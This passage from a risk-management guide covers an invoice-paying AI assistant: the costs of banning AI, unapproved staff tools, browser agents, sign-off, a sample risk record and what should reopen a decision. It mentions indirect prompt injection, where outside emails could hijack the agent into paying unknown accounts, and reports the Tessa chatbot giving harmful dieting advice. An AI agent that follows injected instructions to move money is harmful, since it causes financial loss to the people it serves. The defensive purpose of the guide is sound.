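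The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An organisation should confirm which date now applies to its system before it plans for compliance.

### The case against strict limits

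Critics of strict limits argue that these limits have costs that risk scores leave out. Banning the invoice assistant, for example, would cost the firm £60,000 of staff time a year. DSIT considers fear of unknown risks a significant barrier to useful technology, and warns that an unclear risk appetite "will eventually stifle innovation".

A ban may also fail to remove the risk, because employees who find AI useful may connect their own tools to their work accounts without telling anyone. NCSC-IE found that half of the responding organisations offered cloud-based language models to only some of their staff. It notes that this can be a proportionate precaution, but that in other cases it reflects a gap between approved and unapproved use. A firm that doesn't know about an agent can't limit its payments or keep its logs. The firm may not be insured either. Leung and colleagues found no product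 that publicly claimed to cover employees' unapproved use of AI, and they found several exclusions that applied to such use.

This argument is strong against a total ban when the risk is modest. Suppose that after a ban, staff use unapproved agents that carry a tenth of the original risk. At a success rate of 0.1% per email, the ban prevents about £21,000 of average loss a year but costs £60,000 in lost time, so the firm is worse off. At 1%, it prevents about £210,000, which is more than it costs. The calculation ignores any time the unapproved agents save, which would slightly reduce the cost of the ban.

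The argument is weaker against limits on particular tools. Staff mostly turn to unapproved AI for help with reading, writing and searching, and the firm can provide that without letting the assistant pay unknown recipients. An employee would also find it easier to paste an email into a private chatbot than to connect the chatbot to the firm's bank. The best reply to the critics is therefore to provide an approved assistant that does most of what staff want, with tight limits on the few actions that could cause a serious loss.

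Browser agents complicate this reply because they can act in any account the employee is logged in to, possibly including one on the bank's website. OpenAI's Atlas browser includes such an agent, and Anthropic offers Claude for Chrome. OpenAI was still strengthening Atlas against injections in December 2025, and Leung and colleagues cite that work as a sign that indirect injection remains one of the main ways to attack such systems. The GPT-Red paper described earlier shows that OpenAI's researchers don't consider the problem solved.

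A company can reasonably sell a product with an unsolved flaw if it decides that the benefits are worth the remaining risk, but it makes that decision for itself. The supplier earns money from all its users, while the user whose agent is hijacked loses their own money. Releasing a browser agent shows that the supplier is willing to bear its share of the risk, so buyers still have to assess the risk that falls on them.

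### Who signs, and what the record contains

DSIT advises that a department's board should ideally approve its appetite for AI risk. Senior leaders set the appetite and tolerance, and an AI governance officer oversees how the organisation applies them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an organisation's policies should define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risk.

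The person who accepts a risk should control the budget that would cover the loss and have the power to switch the system off. In the manufacturing firm, that is probably the finance director. The accounts manager benefits from the time saved but couldn't cover a large loss, and the developer who built the assistant may be too confident in it. The finance director could accept, for a fixed period, a score between the firm's appetite and its tolerance. Only the board could allow a higher score, and it would have to do so by openly changing the limit.

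DSIT supplies a workbook for recording each risk, its assessment and its treatment, and lets teams use an existing risk register if it tracks the safeguards and their owners. The table shows an example record for the invoice assistant with the £150,000 limit and the register check.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Invoice assistant, with the name and version of its model |
| Tools | Can pay suppliers; cannot send email or search staff files |
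| Untrusted content | Outside email and attached invoices |
| Risk before safeguards | 4 × 5 = 20 over one year, using the highest impact |
| Safeguards | Yearly limit of £150,000 on payments to new accounts, enforced by the bank; supplier register check |
| Remaining risk | 2 × 3 = 6, or an average loss of at most £30,000 a year |
| Evidence | Dates and results of attack tests on the firm's own set-up |
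| Insurance | The insurer's written answer on whether the policy covers a hijacked agent |
| Response plan | Who calls the bank, stops the assistant and cancels its tokens |
| Owner and expiry | Finance director; the acceptance ends after six months |

The average loss is £150,000 multiplied by 20%, the top of the likelihood band. The record should also note any disagreement about the ratings, so that the next reviewer knows which ones were guesses.

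### What reopens the decision

A risk acceptance covers the system as it was when somebody signed. DSIT names changes in data, model updates, new uses and outside events as possible sources of new risks. For an agent, the clearest source is a new tool, because it can raise the impact immediately. Before the firm lets the invoice assistant send email, it needs a new score for data theft, because the record above will no longer describe the assistant.

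A new data source, such as a public enquiries inbox, can raise the likelihood without changing what the assistant can do. The firm should also reassess the risk after an attempted attack, even a failed one, because its estimate of hostile emails may have been too low. If it relied on insurance to lower the score, it should review the risk at each renewal. Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow AI cover by revising definitions and forms, without adding an obvious exclusion.

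A change of model is easier to miss, because the supplier may make it and the assistant may look the same to its users. NCSC-IE describes a case from outside security in which the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot, Tessa, in 2023 after a move to a generative AI system led it to give harmful dieting advice. NCSC-IE reports that the incident was attributed to insufficient testing and risk assessment after the update. A newer model will often resist injection better, but the firm can't assume it will with the firm's own tools and documents. The firm can run its attack tests on the new version before switching, and have a person make the payments until it has the results.
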